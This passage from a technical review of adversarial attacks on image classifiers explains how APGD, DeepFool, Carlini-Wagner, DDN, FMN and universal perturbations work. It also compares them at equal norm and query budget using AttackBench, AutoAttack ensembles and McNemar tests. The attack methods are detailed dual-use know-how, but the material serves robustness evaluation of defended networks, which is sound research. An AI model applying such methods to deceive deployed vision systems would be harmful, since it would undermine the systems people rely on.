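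APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball. Under L∞, a step that long moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one of its limits, wherever it started. If APGD starts from the original image, its first move is therefore the same as FGSM's. Later moves add momentum by combining 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous movement.

APGD can halve its step size at set checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It does so if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not reduced at that checkpoint. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

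APGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The longer run keeps its large steps for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Cutting a long run short to match another attack's computation would therefore underrate APGD.

The choice of loss matters too. If a network gives the true label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes none of its labels, was enough to make PGD far more effective. They therefore ran a second version of APGD on the difference of logits ratio,

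$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where z_y is the true label's logit and z_{π₁} and z_{π₃} are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged.

### DeepFool

DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between labels and moves there. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, which computes f(x) = w·x + b and returns one label if f is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so r cannot be shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. It has exactly that length if it points straight along w or against it:

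$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Take an image with two pixel values, x = (0.6, 0.6), and let f(x) = 7x₁ + x₂ − 4. Then f(x) = 0.8, w = (7, 1), ‖w‖₂ = 7.07 and ‖w‖₁ = 8. DeepFool's shortest route to the boundary has length 0.8/7.07 = 0.113. FGSM moves both values by ε, which lowers f by 8ε, so it reaches the boundary at ε = 0.8/8 = 0.1.

| Perturbation that reaches the boundary | δ | L2 | L∞ |
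|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (−0.112, −0.016) | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| FGSM with the smallest sufficient ε | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.141 | 0.100 |

FGSM's perturbation is 25% larger than DeepFool's in L2, while DeepFool's is 12% larger in L∞. DeepFool has an L∞ version, which takes a step of size |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in the sign direction. Here it would return the same perturbation as the FGSM one in the table.

If none of the d weights is zero, FGSM's perturbation is √d‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times as long in L2 as DeepFool's. This ratio is 1 if all the weights have the same magnitude, and it approaches √d when one weight is far larger than all the others combined. For a large number of weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, it is about 1.25. The 25-fold gap on GoogLeNet would therefore require a very uneven gradient, or other causes such as curved decision boundaries and the use of one ε for the whole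 dataset.

A real network has curved boundaries and more than two labels. For every label k other than the current label y, DeepFool computes the difference in scores, f_k − f_y, and the gradient of that difference. It divides the absolute difference by the L2 norm of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary with label k. It then steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the process from the new point until the label changes.

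The nearest boundary does not always belong to the label with the second-highest score. Suppose the current label scores 5, label A scores 3 and label B scores 1, and the gradients of the score differences have norms of 10 for A and 40 for B. Then A's boundary is 2/10 = 0.2 away and B's is 4/40 = 0.1 away, so DeepFool moves towards B.

The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where the label has not changed. DeepFool therefore overshoots slightly by multiplying the final perturbation by 1.02. In the two-pixel example, this raises the length from 0.113 to 0.115.

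Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three iterations. But each iteration needs a gradient for every label it considers, so the iteration count understates the number of queries. They acknowledge that the method is greedy. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but the steps together need not be the shortest path from the original image.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

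The Carlini-Wagner attack reduces the size of the perturbation throughout the search. In its untargeted L2 form, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where Z(x′)_i is the logit for label i, and c and κ are settings. The function f is a margin loss: it measures how far the true label's logit is ahead of its closest rival. With κ = 0, it falls to zero at the boundary and stays there. Beyond the boundary, only the size term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original.

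Carlini and Wagner chose this penalty over cross-entropy because a single value of c could work throughout the search. On their networks, the average gradient of the cross-entropy penalty was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. With cross-entropy, a c large enough to start the search would therefore be far too large by the end. But the logits changed almost linearly between the two images.

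The attack also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because the next step no longer starts from the point the optimiser computed. Clipping inside the function being minimised can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables, x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), and let the optimiser adjust w freely. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1.

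The constant c determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. In the two-pixel example, moving a distance t in DeepFool's direction gives a total of t² + c·max(0.8 − 7.07t, 0). If c is below 0.032, the minimum comes before the boundary and the attack fails. At any larger c, the minimum is exactly at the boundary, t = 0.113. On a real network, too large a c also makes the attack worse, because the early steps work towards changing the label and do little to limit the size of the perturbation.

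The attack therefore searches for c separately for each image. It raises c after a failed run, lowers it after a successful one, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports best values of c from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, and often higher ones for adversarially trained networks. A single c for a whole dataset would fail on some images and produce needlessly large perturbations on others.

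Setting κ above zero makes the perturbation larger, because the penalty keeps falling until a wrong label scores κ higher than the true one. In the two-pixel example, κ = 0.4 requires f to fall from 0.8 to −0.4, so the perturbation grows from 0.113 to 0.170. Carlini and Wagner raised κ to make adversarial examples that also fool other networks. When they trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at about κ = 20.

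A comparison of minimum distances therefore needs κ = 0. The same positive κ is also harder to reach on some networks than on others, because it is measured in logits, whose scale varies. Carlini and Wagner measured an average L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a network trained with defensive distillation, a defence that increases the logits as a side effect, so a margin of 20 is very large on the first network but small on the second.

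The L∞ version needs a different size term because the L∞ norm penalises only the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another grows, so the search can oscillate without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes were below τ, they multiplied τ by 0.9 and continued.

Rounding is the last step for all versions, because a stored image can only contain whole grey levels. For perturbations this small, rounding can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed in their tests. The reported distance should be that of the rounded and repaired image.

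### DDN and FMN

Searching for c means repeating the whole optimisation several times. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) avoids this by changing the allowed length during a single run. It starts with an L2 length of ε = 1 and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a step along the loss gradient, scaled to a chosen length, and add it to δ.
2. Reduce ε by 5% if the current image already fools the network, or increase it by 5% if not.
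3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε, and clip the image to the valid range.

DDN returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. Near the boundary, ε alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of changes multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it drifts downwards while the gradient steps keep improving the direction of δ. Rony and colleagues chose 5% because 100 consecutive reductions shrink the length from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one grey level in one value.

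FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends the idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that rescaling δ to an exact length works poorly in these norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. FMN therefore treats ε as an upper limit and projects δ only if its norm exceeds ε.

Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN sets the limit with DeepFool's distance formula:

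$$\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{f(x_{k-1})}{\|\nabla f(x_{k-1})\|_q},$$

where f is the margin between the true label and its closest rival. For an L2 attack q = 2, for L∞ q = 1, and for L1 q = ∞. On the two-pixel example, the first limit is 0.113 for L2 and 0.1 for L∞, which are the exact distances. After the first success, FMN reduces ε by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the network and increases it whenever it does not. The percentage shrinks over the run, which damps the oscillation. *HO-FMN* (2024), a method for tuning FMN's settings, starts with no limit on ε, so that the attack can explore freely until its first success.

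FMN sets the size of its gradient step by L2 length, whichever norm it is minimising. On CIFAR-10, a step of L2 length 1 changes each input value by only 0.018 if it is spread evenly. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 1 to 10 for L0, L1 and L2, but 10 to 1,000 for L∞. Someone who switches from L2 to L∞ without changing the step size may get larger distances only because the attack moved too slowly.

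### Getting a distance from a fixed-budget attack

The image-by-image search that Carlini and Wagner used for FGSM, and for BIM as well, goes as follows:

1. Record d(x) = 0 if the network already mislabels the image.
2. Otherwise, run the attack at a range of budgets, and measure each successful perturbation after clipping and rounding.
3. Record the smallest measured size as d(x), or infinity if no budget up to the chosen maximum works.

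For FGSM, the best search is a scan from small ε to large. The gradient at x does not depend on ε, so the scan needs only one backward pass, plus one forward pass for each ε. Perturbations of 8-bit images have at most 255 possible nonzero L∞ sizes, so the scan can try them all. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate values, is riskier because FGSM can succeed at one ε and fail at a larger one.

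PGD has to start again for each ε because ε affects every projection. Bisection is more reasonable here because a larger ball contains every smaller one, so a perfect search that succeeded at one ε would succeed at all larger ones. Eight runs are enough to identify one of 255 grey levels. PGD's imperfect search can mislead the bisection, so a few extra runs just below the result are a useful check.

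The step size should change with ε. Carlini and Wagner kept BIM's step at 1/256, so at ε = 0.3 a pixel needs 77 steps to reach its limit. A number of steps that works well for small ε can therefore be too few to reach the limit when ε is large. A step proportional to ε avoids this. Among the six versions of PGD that Croce and Hein compared, the one with momentum and a step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

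Many attack implementations return the last image they produce, even if an earlier one fooled the network with a smaller change. To avoid this, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses a wrapper around the model to record the best adversarial example found during the run.

A search over ε does not make FGSM a good minimum-distortion attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the search only shortens the perturbation along the sign direction, and that a smaller one may exist in another direction. FGSM's query count should also include the queries used in the search.

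### Getting a success rate from a minimum-distortion attack

The success rate at budget ε is the share of correctly classified images with d(x) ≤ ε, so computing it from d(x) requires no further attacks.

Rony and colleagues used distances in this way to test the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and DDN, and took the smallest distance for each image. They then used the same set of distances to calculate robust accuracy at two L2 budgets, by counting the images whose smallest distance exceeded each budget. Robust accuracy was 67.3% at a budget of 1.5 and 38.6% at 2.0.

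The distance has to be measured in the same norm as the budget. An L2 attack's perturbations can be measured in L∞ and counted at an L∞ budget, but the result then describes an attack that was minimising L2 distance. DeepFool's overshoot also changes the count slightly near the threshold, since a perturbation of length 0.495 becomes 0.505 and no longer counts at ε = 0.5.

A comparison needs a consistent rule for assigning a distance to failed attacks. Pintor and colleagues give them an infinite distance, so they never count as successes. When computing medians, Rony and colleagues instead used the distance to a uniform grey image. This makes little difference at small ε, but at a very large ε a failed attack would count as a success.

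The following invented example converts both kinds of result. Four images are correctly classified, and all sizes are L∞ on the 0–255 scale.

| Image | Budgets at which FGSM succeeds, out of 2, 4, 8 and 16 | FGSM distance | Minimum-distortion attack's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | none | ∞ | 9 |

At ε = 8, the minimum-distortion attack has a success rate of 75%. A single run of FGSM at ε = 8 fools only image 1, a rate of 25%. FGSM with a search over perturbation sizes has a rate of 50%, because the perturbation of size 4 that fools image 2 is also within the budget of 8. Both FGSM figures are legitimate, but the search takes more computation. If the minimum-distortion attack can search for its best size on each image, the 50% figure is the fairer comparison.

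### Why stretching a DeepFool perturbation is a different attack

Multiplying each DeepFool perturbation by ε/d(x) gives them all length ε, but does not necessarily make the comparison fairer. On a linear two-class classifier the rescaling would be harmless, because the shortest route to the boundary is also the direction that lowers f fastest. On a real network, DeepFool computes a direction that reaches a nearby boundary and does not take into account what lies beyond it. PGD at the same ε searches the whole ball for a point with high loss, and may find a quite different direction.

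Stretching cannot improve the success rate either. If d(x) is below ε, the original perturbation already counts as a success, and stretching it can only preserve or lose that success. Suppose the wrong label occupies a thin strip between distances 1.0 and 1.4 along DeepFool's direction, with the true label on both sides. DeepFool stops at 1.02 and succeeds, but stretching its perturbation to 2 moves the input back into the true label's region. If d(x) is above ε, multiplying by ε/d(x) shortens the perturbation, so it usually no longer reaches the boundary.

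Stretching does change how far the image goes past the boundary, which can affect the network's confidence and whether the example fools other networks. For those purposes, a higher κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack works better, because the optimiser then searches for a new perturbation that achieves the larger margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stretched DeepFool perturbations by factors of two and three to create training data. Networks fine-tuned on the stretched images were less robust than those fine-tuned on the unstretched ones. Their explanation was that large perturbations can change which digit an image shows, and they illustrated this with a handwritten 1 that turned into a 7.

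## Comparing those attacks at equal norm and equal computation

Two perturbations of the same norm can take very different amounts of computation to find, and iteration counts do not measure that computation. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query. One step of DDN or FMN takes one of each, so 1,000 steps use 2,000 queries. Some implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which adds a second backward pass, so 2,000 queries allow only about 667 steps. Restarts multiply the number of queries. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST with 100 steps from each of 20 starts, which takes 4,000 queries at a single ε. An internal search for settings can take far more. Trying ten values of the Carlini-Wagner constant c, at 10,000 steps each, takes 200,000 queries.

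AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at AAAI 2025, gives every attack the same maximum number of queries per image and then compares the sizes of the perturbations they find. It covers about 20 attacks in 102 implementations, drawn from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, although the runs it lists (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) add up to 650.

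### How AttackBench limits computation

AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes. Its wrapper around the network keeps this count and saves the smallest successful perturbation. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code can finish without crashing but makes no further progress.

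A fixed-budget attack has to split its 2,000 queries among ten runs at different values of ε. Under L∞, the first run uses ε = 1/255. The search doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that works and one that does not, and then it bisects the interval between them. If PGD needs 5/255 on some image, it fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. The six remaining runs narrow the interval to a sixteenth of a grey level. Each run has only about 100 steps, while DDN can use 1,000 steps for one continuous search.

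Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks with their default settings on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one was undefended, two were adversarially trained, one had a certified defence (it was trained for provable robustness) and one had obfuscated gradients, which mislead gradient-based attacks. Of the four ImageNet networks, one was undefended and three were adversarially trained.

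### The optimality score

AttackBench summarises the whole robustness curve in one number. Let ρ be the network's accuracy before any attack, and let A be the area under the attack's curve. Let A* be the area under the best known curve, which uses the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Both areas stop at ε₀, the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. The score is

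$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose ρ = 0.95 and ε₀ = 2.5. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.375 under its curve. If A = 0.95 and A* = 0.60, the score is (2.375 − 0.95)/(2.375 − 0.60) = 1.425/1.775, or about 0.80. An attack that matched the best known distance on every image would score 1. The benchmark averages the scores over networks and reports this global score as a percentage.

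The area A is the mean distance, with every distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The score is therefore the total amount by which an attack's distances fall below ε₀, divided by the same total for the best known distances. This can reverse a ranking by mean distance. In the earlier invented example, attack A needed 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 14 on ten images, and attack B needed 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. Assume that both lists give the images in the same order. Attack B has the lower mean, 6.0 against 6.5. But the largest of the best distances is 8, so ε₀ = 8 and attack A's four largest distances all count as 8. Attack A then scores 0.90 and attack B scores 0.65.

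Adding an eleventh image on which both attacks need a distance of 30 raises ε₀ to 30. A's large distances then count in full, and the order reverses, with B leading by 0.96 to 0.94. Both scores also move closer to 1.

So the score depends on budgets that may not matter in practice. On one of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the L∞ curves extend to about 0.25, roughly eight times the usual 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the better measure if that is the only budget of interest.

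### Results by norm

The table gives CIFAR-10 scores for the attacks described in the previous section. Each entry is the best average score among implementations that fooled the network on at least 95% of images with no limit on ε. Some of these averages are in the paper's summary tables, and the rest can be calculated from its scores for individual networks.

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
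| FGSM | 28 | 38 | 63 |
| BIM | 56 | 88 | 95 |
| PGD | 56 | 83 | 93 |
| APGD | 91 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepFool | – | 41 | 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 82 | 63 |
| DDN | – | 93 | – |
| FMN | 90 | 91 | 90 |

The L1 entry for APGD is for a version designed for that norm. This version adjusts how many pixel values it changes at each step. Under L0, FMN scores 85 and σ-zero, a newer attack designed for L0, scores 98.

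APGD does well even though it has to use queries to search over ε. Under L2 it ties with DDN overall, although DDN leads by 89 to 81 on the certified network and APGD leads by 93 to 83 on the one with obfuscated gradients.

The leading attacks score closer together on ImageNet. Under L2, DDN scores 98.6, BIM 97.3, FMN 97.1 and APGD 95.9. Under L∞, a version of APGD that targets several wrong labels in turn scores highest, at 99.2, and FMN, BIM and plain APGD score between 97 and 98.2. Cinà and colleagues dropped some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, and FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are not among the leading attacks on ImageNet.

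Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its raw size does not determine the step length. None of the attacks that ranked first under any norm uses a fixed step size.

FGSM falls behind because extra queries only let it try other sizes of the same perturbation. It typically made 40 forward and 20 backward passes, 3% of the 2,000-query cap. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes. On the undefended network under L2, the Foolbox library's DeepFool used about 160 queries and scored 67, while DDN used all 2,000 and scored 98.

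The cap is thus only a maximum, and the attacks did not all use the same amount of computation. DeepFool's run on that network took 21 seconds and DDN's took 262. A cap of 160 queries would have limited DDN to 80 steps, but AttackBench reports no results for that case.

DeepFool's low score on one network, the one with obfuscated gradients, also lowers its average. It fooled that network on every image but scored 0.9 out of 100, because almost all its perturbations were about as large as ε₀ or larger.

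### The lowest scores

The benchmark also lists the five worst-performing entries in each norm on CIFAR-10. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another software library. EAD is related to the Carlini-Wagner attack but adds an L1 term. BB is the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image the network already mislabels and moves along the boundary towards the original.

| Norm | Lowest-scoring entries |
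|---|---|
| L1 | PGD in Foolbox 55.6, EAD in ART 53.3, FGSM 28, APGD in ART 25.6, BB in Foolbox 38 |
| L2 | DeepFool in Foolbox 40.6, FGSM 37.9, DeepFool in ART 32.3, BB in Foolbox 30.9, BIM in ART 22.6 |
| L∞ | APGD in ART 77.5, FGSM 62.9, Carlini-Wagner 62.5, DeepFool in Foolbox 46.8, BB in Foolbox 32 |

The 38 for BB under L1 looks like a mistake. It matches BB's success rate in that row, but BB's scores on the five networks average about 24, which would put it last.

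BB probably scored low because it failed to start. On the undefended network under L2, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and its success rate was 5.4%. The network mislabels 5.2% of the images without any attack, and AttackBench counts those as successes.

Some other low scores don't fit the formula. On the same network, APGD in the TorchAttacks library made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, so it fooled no images beyond those the network already misclassified. Its score should be zero, but it is 66.2 in the L2 table. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing attacks that fooled nearly every image than for ranking attacks that failed.

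### One attack in several implementations

The five best attacks under L2 on CIFAR-10 are within about two points of one another. Implementations of the same attack can differ by 60 points or more.

| Attack and test | Higher-scoring code | Lower-scoring code |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1, CIFAR-10 | Original, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
| BIM, L2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |
| FMN, L2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |
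| APGD, L2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9 | Original, 36.2 |
| APGD, L∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0 | Original, 39.1 |

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these gaps to default settings. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts use up queries at each ε, so the search reaches the query cap before testing smaller values of ε. On ImageNet, the original APGD code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio.

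Neither gap is strong evidence about the algorithm. Someone who took APGD from ART and FMN from AdvLib would conclude that FMN is far better under L1, but their best implementations perform almost equally well. Using the authors' own code doesn't fully avoid the problem, since it did much worse than AdvLib's on ImageNet. Some implementations also have bugs: DeepFool in TorchAttacks can crash on a batch that contains a particular label, and FMN in Foolbox can crash under L0.

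### Was the Carlini-Wagner attack cut too short?

Most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack default to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack so that the whole search over both c and the perturbation fits within 2,000 queries. With ten values of c, that leaves about 100 steps for each. The scores therefore don't measure how well the attack performs at its intended length, and it would be unfair to call it weak based on them.

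But exempting it from the cap would have given it perhaps a hundred times as much computation as DDN. The loss also seems to be concentrated on certain networks. Under L2, the implementation in the CleverHans library scores just over 95 on the undefended network and on both adversarially trained ones, where DDN scores between 96.6 and 98. It scores 44 on the certified network and 61 on the one with obfuscated gradients, where DDN also drops, to 89 and 83. So on three of the five networks, the shortened search can account for a gap of no more than three points. Rerunning the attack at caps of 20,000 and 200,000 queries would show how much it contributes to the larger gaps on the other two.

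The L∞ result is harder to excuse. There the attack averages about 63, no better than FGSM, at a cost of many more queries.

### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

No single attack in AttackBench matched the best known distance on every image, so combining several should help. AutoAttack, the usual test for defended networks, combines four at a fixed ε: APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on the difference of logits ratio, the minimum-distortion attack FAB, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

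Under L∞, the number of queries AutoAttack makes rises almost linearly with a network's robust accuracy, as it would if each attack ran only on images on which the earlier attacks had failed. Scionis and colleagues measured 192 queries on a network whose robust accuracy was zero and 6,691 on one where it was 67.8%.

In July 2026 they proposed ensembles with fixed totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Their pool contained seven minimum-distortion attacks, including FMN, DDN and a new version of APGD that adjusts ε during a single run, as well as random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. Their algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to the run that raises the average optimality score most per query added. They chose the allocations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each.

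No L2 ensemble of any size includes DDN, although DDN shared first place under L2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench. An attack helps an ensemble when it finds smaller perturbations on images where the other members do badly, and a high individual score does not guarantee that.

The next table shows the number of held-out networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The three numbers in each cell are for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

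| Norm | Optimality score over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at the customary ε |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8, 12, 13 of 13 | 2, 7, 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12, 12, 12 of 13 | 13, 13, 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 9, 10, 10 of 13 | 4, 5, 5 of 13 |

The L2 result is the most convincing. On seven of the 13 networks, AutoAttack used between 5,872 and 7,006 queries, yet the 4,000-query ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points more.

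The results at 12,000 queries are weaker evidence of the ensemble's efficiency, because AutoAttack used fewer queries on every network. Under L∞, the ensemble did worse than AutoAttack at the customary ε by 0.2 points on average, despite the extra queries.

The scores over the whole curve are probably slightly biased toward the ensembles. AutoAttack gives no distance per image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, the interpolation lowers AutoAttack's score. Many of the differences under L∞ are only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, so this could matter. The comparison at the customary ε needs no interpolation.

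### Rankings of defences

The same study used AutoAttack to rank defended networks at ten values of ε. Across these values, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under L∞, and most of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by five or more under L2. Some pairs of networks swap order only above the customary budget, so a leaderboard at that budget doesn't show the change.

Changing the norm has a larger effect. Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by the area under the whole curve, using the 12,000-query ensembles. One CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks came first of 20 under L∞, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. Another, trained against L1 attacks, came first under L1, third under L2 and 16th under L∞.

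More queries can only lower a measured curve, so an evaluator can sometimes rank two networks without running every query on both. If one network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below another's after 12,000, running the remaining 8,000 queries on the first cannot reverse the order. If its curve lies above the other's, the evaluator has to continue.

### Holding the size of each step constant

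*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller experiment that equalised the perturbation at every step. The researchers attacked an undefended ImageNet network on 1,000 images, aiming each time at a chosen wrong label. They computed the step in four ways, using the cross-entropy gradient, its sign (as in BIM), the gradient of the target label's logit, and the gradient of Carlini and Wagner's loss, which involves two logits.

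One test multiplied every step by the same constant, as many papers do. The other rescaled each step so that its absolute changes added up to 5. The table gives the average number of iterations before the network returned the target label.

| Source of the step | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of that gradient | 80 | 116 |
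| Target logit | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 126 | 95 |

When the total absolute change is equalised at each step, the sign step goes from fastest to slowest. Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that BIM's reputation for speed comes from taking larger steps. That is partly fair, but the total absolute change is the L1 norm, which puts a sign step at a disadvantage. They also noted that the sign step's perturbations were much smaller in L∞. If they had equalised the largest change at each step instead, the order might well have reversed again. BIM's score of 95 under L∞ in AttackBench fits this explanation.

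Computing 250 steps took 5.8 seconds with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 5.6 seconds with cross-entropy, so the Carlini-Wagner loss is hardly slower. Most of the attack's computation comes from repeating the search for different values of c.

These tests compared sources of gradients inside a simple loop, without the restarts, step-size rules and searches that make up a complete attack. Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues varied such components more systematically in 2023, testing 576 combinations of parts from known attacks. They found that the best combination depended strongly on the dataset, the robustness of the model and the limits on the attacker.

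### Matched pairs

When two attacks run on the same images, their success rates alone don't show how certain the difference is. Suppose attack A fools 300 of 1,000 images and attack B fools 320. That gap could arise because A alone fools 2 images and B alone fools 22, or because A alone fools 140 and B alone fools 160. Nearly all the disagreements favor B in the first case, while they are almost evenly split in the second. McNemar's test uses only these two counts. Its statistic, the squared difference divided by the sum, is 16.7 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. AttackBench reports no such tests, so its leads of a fraction of a point are best treated as ties.

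In October 2026, Shirian and Vadaei used matched pairs to test their method of steering an L1-type perturbation towards sensitive pixels. Every attack received the same image, budget, per-pixel limits and random seed, and the same starting perturbation where the algorithm allowed it. Each attack had 50 steps and one start. They applied McNemar's test to the paired results and corrected for the number of comparisons.

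Their method needs an extra backward pass to find the sensitive pixels. To check whether this explained its advantage, they removed one of the 50 attack steps, and the success rates stayed the same on all three datasets. But this control doesn't account for forward passes. The method used 103 of them and the APGD baselines used 53, so by AttackBench's count the totals were 154 and 103 queries. The third baseline, PMA, which uses a loss based on probabilities, took 152 queries and is the fairer comparison. The new method beat it on all ten networks, by 2.5 to 17.7 points.

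The comparison is still unequal in one way, because Shirian and Vadaei tuned the steering strength on 100 separate images from each dataset and report no similar tuning for the baselines. Their experiment also tests only one addition to a gradient attack, under an unusual constraint, so it does not rank FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the others. The same design is easy to apply to those attacks, although DeepFool has no random start to share with them.

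## Universal perturbations against image-specific ones

The attacks in the last two sections compute a new δ for each image, while a universal attack computes one δ in advance for all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a δ that meets two conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\big[k(x+\delta) \ne k(x)\big] \ge 1-\tau,$$

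where k(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, and τ is the share of images that may keep their label. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate. It covers all natural images, including those the attacker has never seen.

Their algorithm builds δ from a set of training images:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding δ already changes its label, go on to the next one.
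3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + δ to find a short extra step r that changes the label.
4. Replace δ with δ + r, and project the result back to the budget.
5. Keep passing through the images until δ fools the desired share of them.

The projection can undo earlier progress. Suppose there are two images, each with two pixel values. The first image changes label once δ₁ reaches 1, and the second image once δ₂ reaches 1. Under an L∞ budget of 1, the algorithm moves to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), and fools both. Under an L2 budget of 1.2, the projection shrinks (1, 1) to (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither. Later passes also fail in this way, although (1, 0) is within the budget and fools one image.

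Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced the DeepFool steps with gradient ascent on the average loss over N training images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i),\, \beta\}.$$

β caps the loss because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a huge loss on a few images could otherwise outweigh the rest. Each step averages the gradient over a batch of images, moves δ, and projects it. This is essentially PGD with one δ for all images. As with image-specific attacks, normalising the gradient helps. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, using the raw gradient lowered a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%, while using the gradient's sign lowered accuracy to 13.8%.

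Shafahi and colleagues also compared the two algorithms on ImageNet, giving each the same L∞ budget and ten passes over the same 5,000 images. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, the DeepFool-based algorithm lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds. Gradient ascent lowered it to 22.5% in 953 seconds.

### What a single perturbation costs and what it buys

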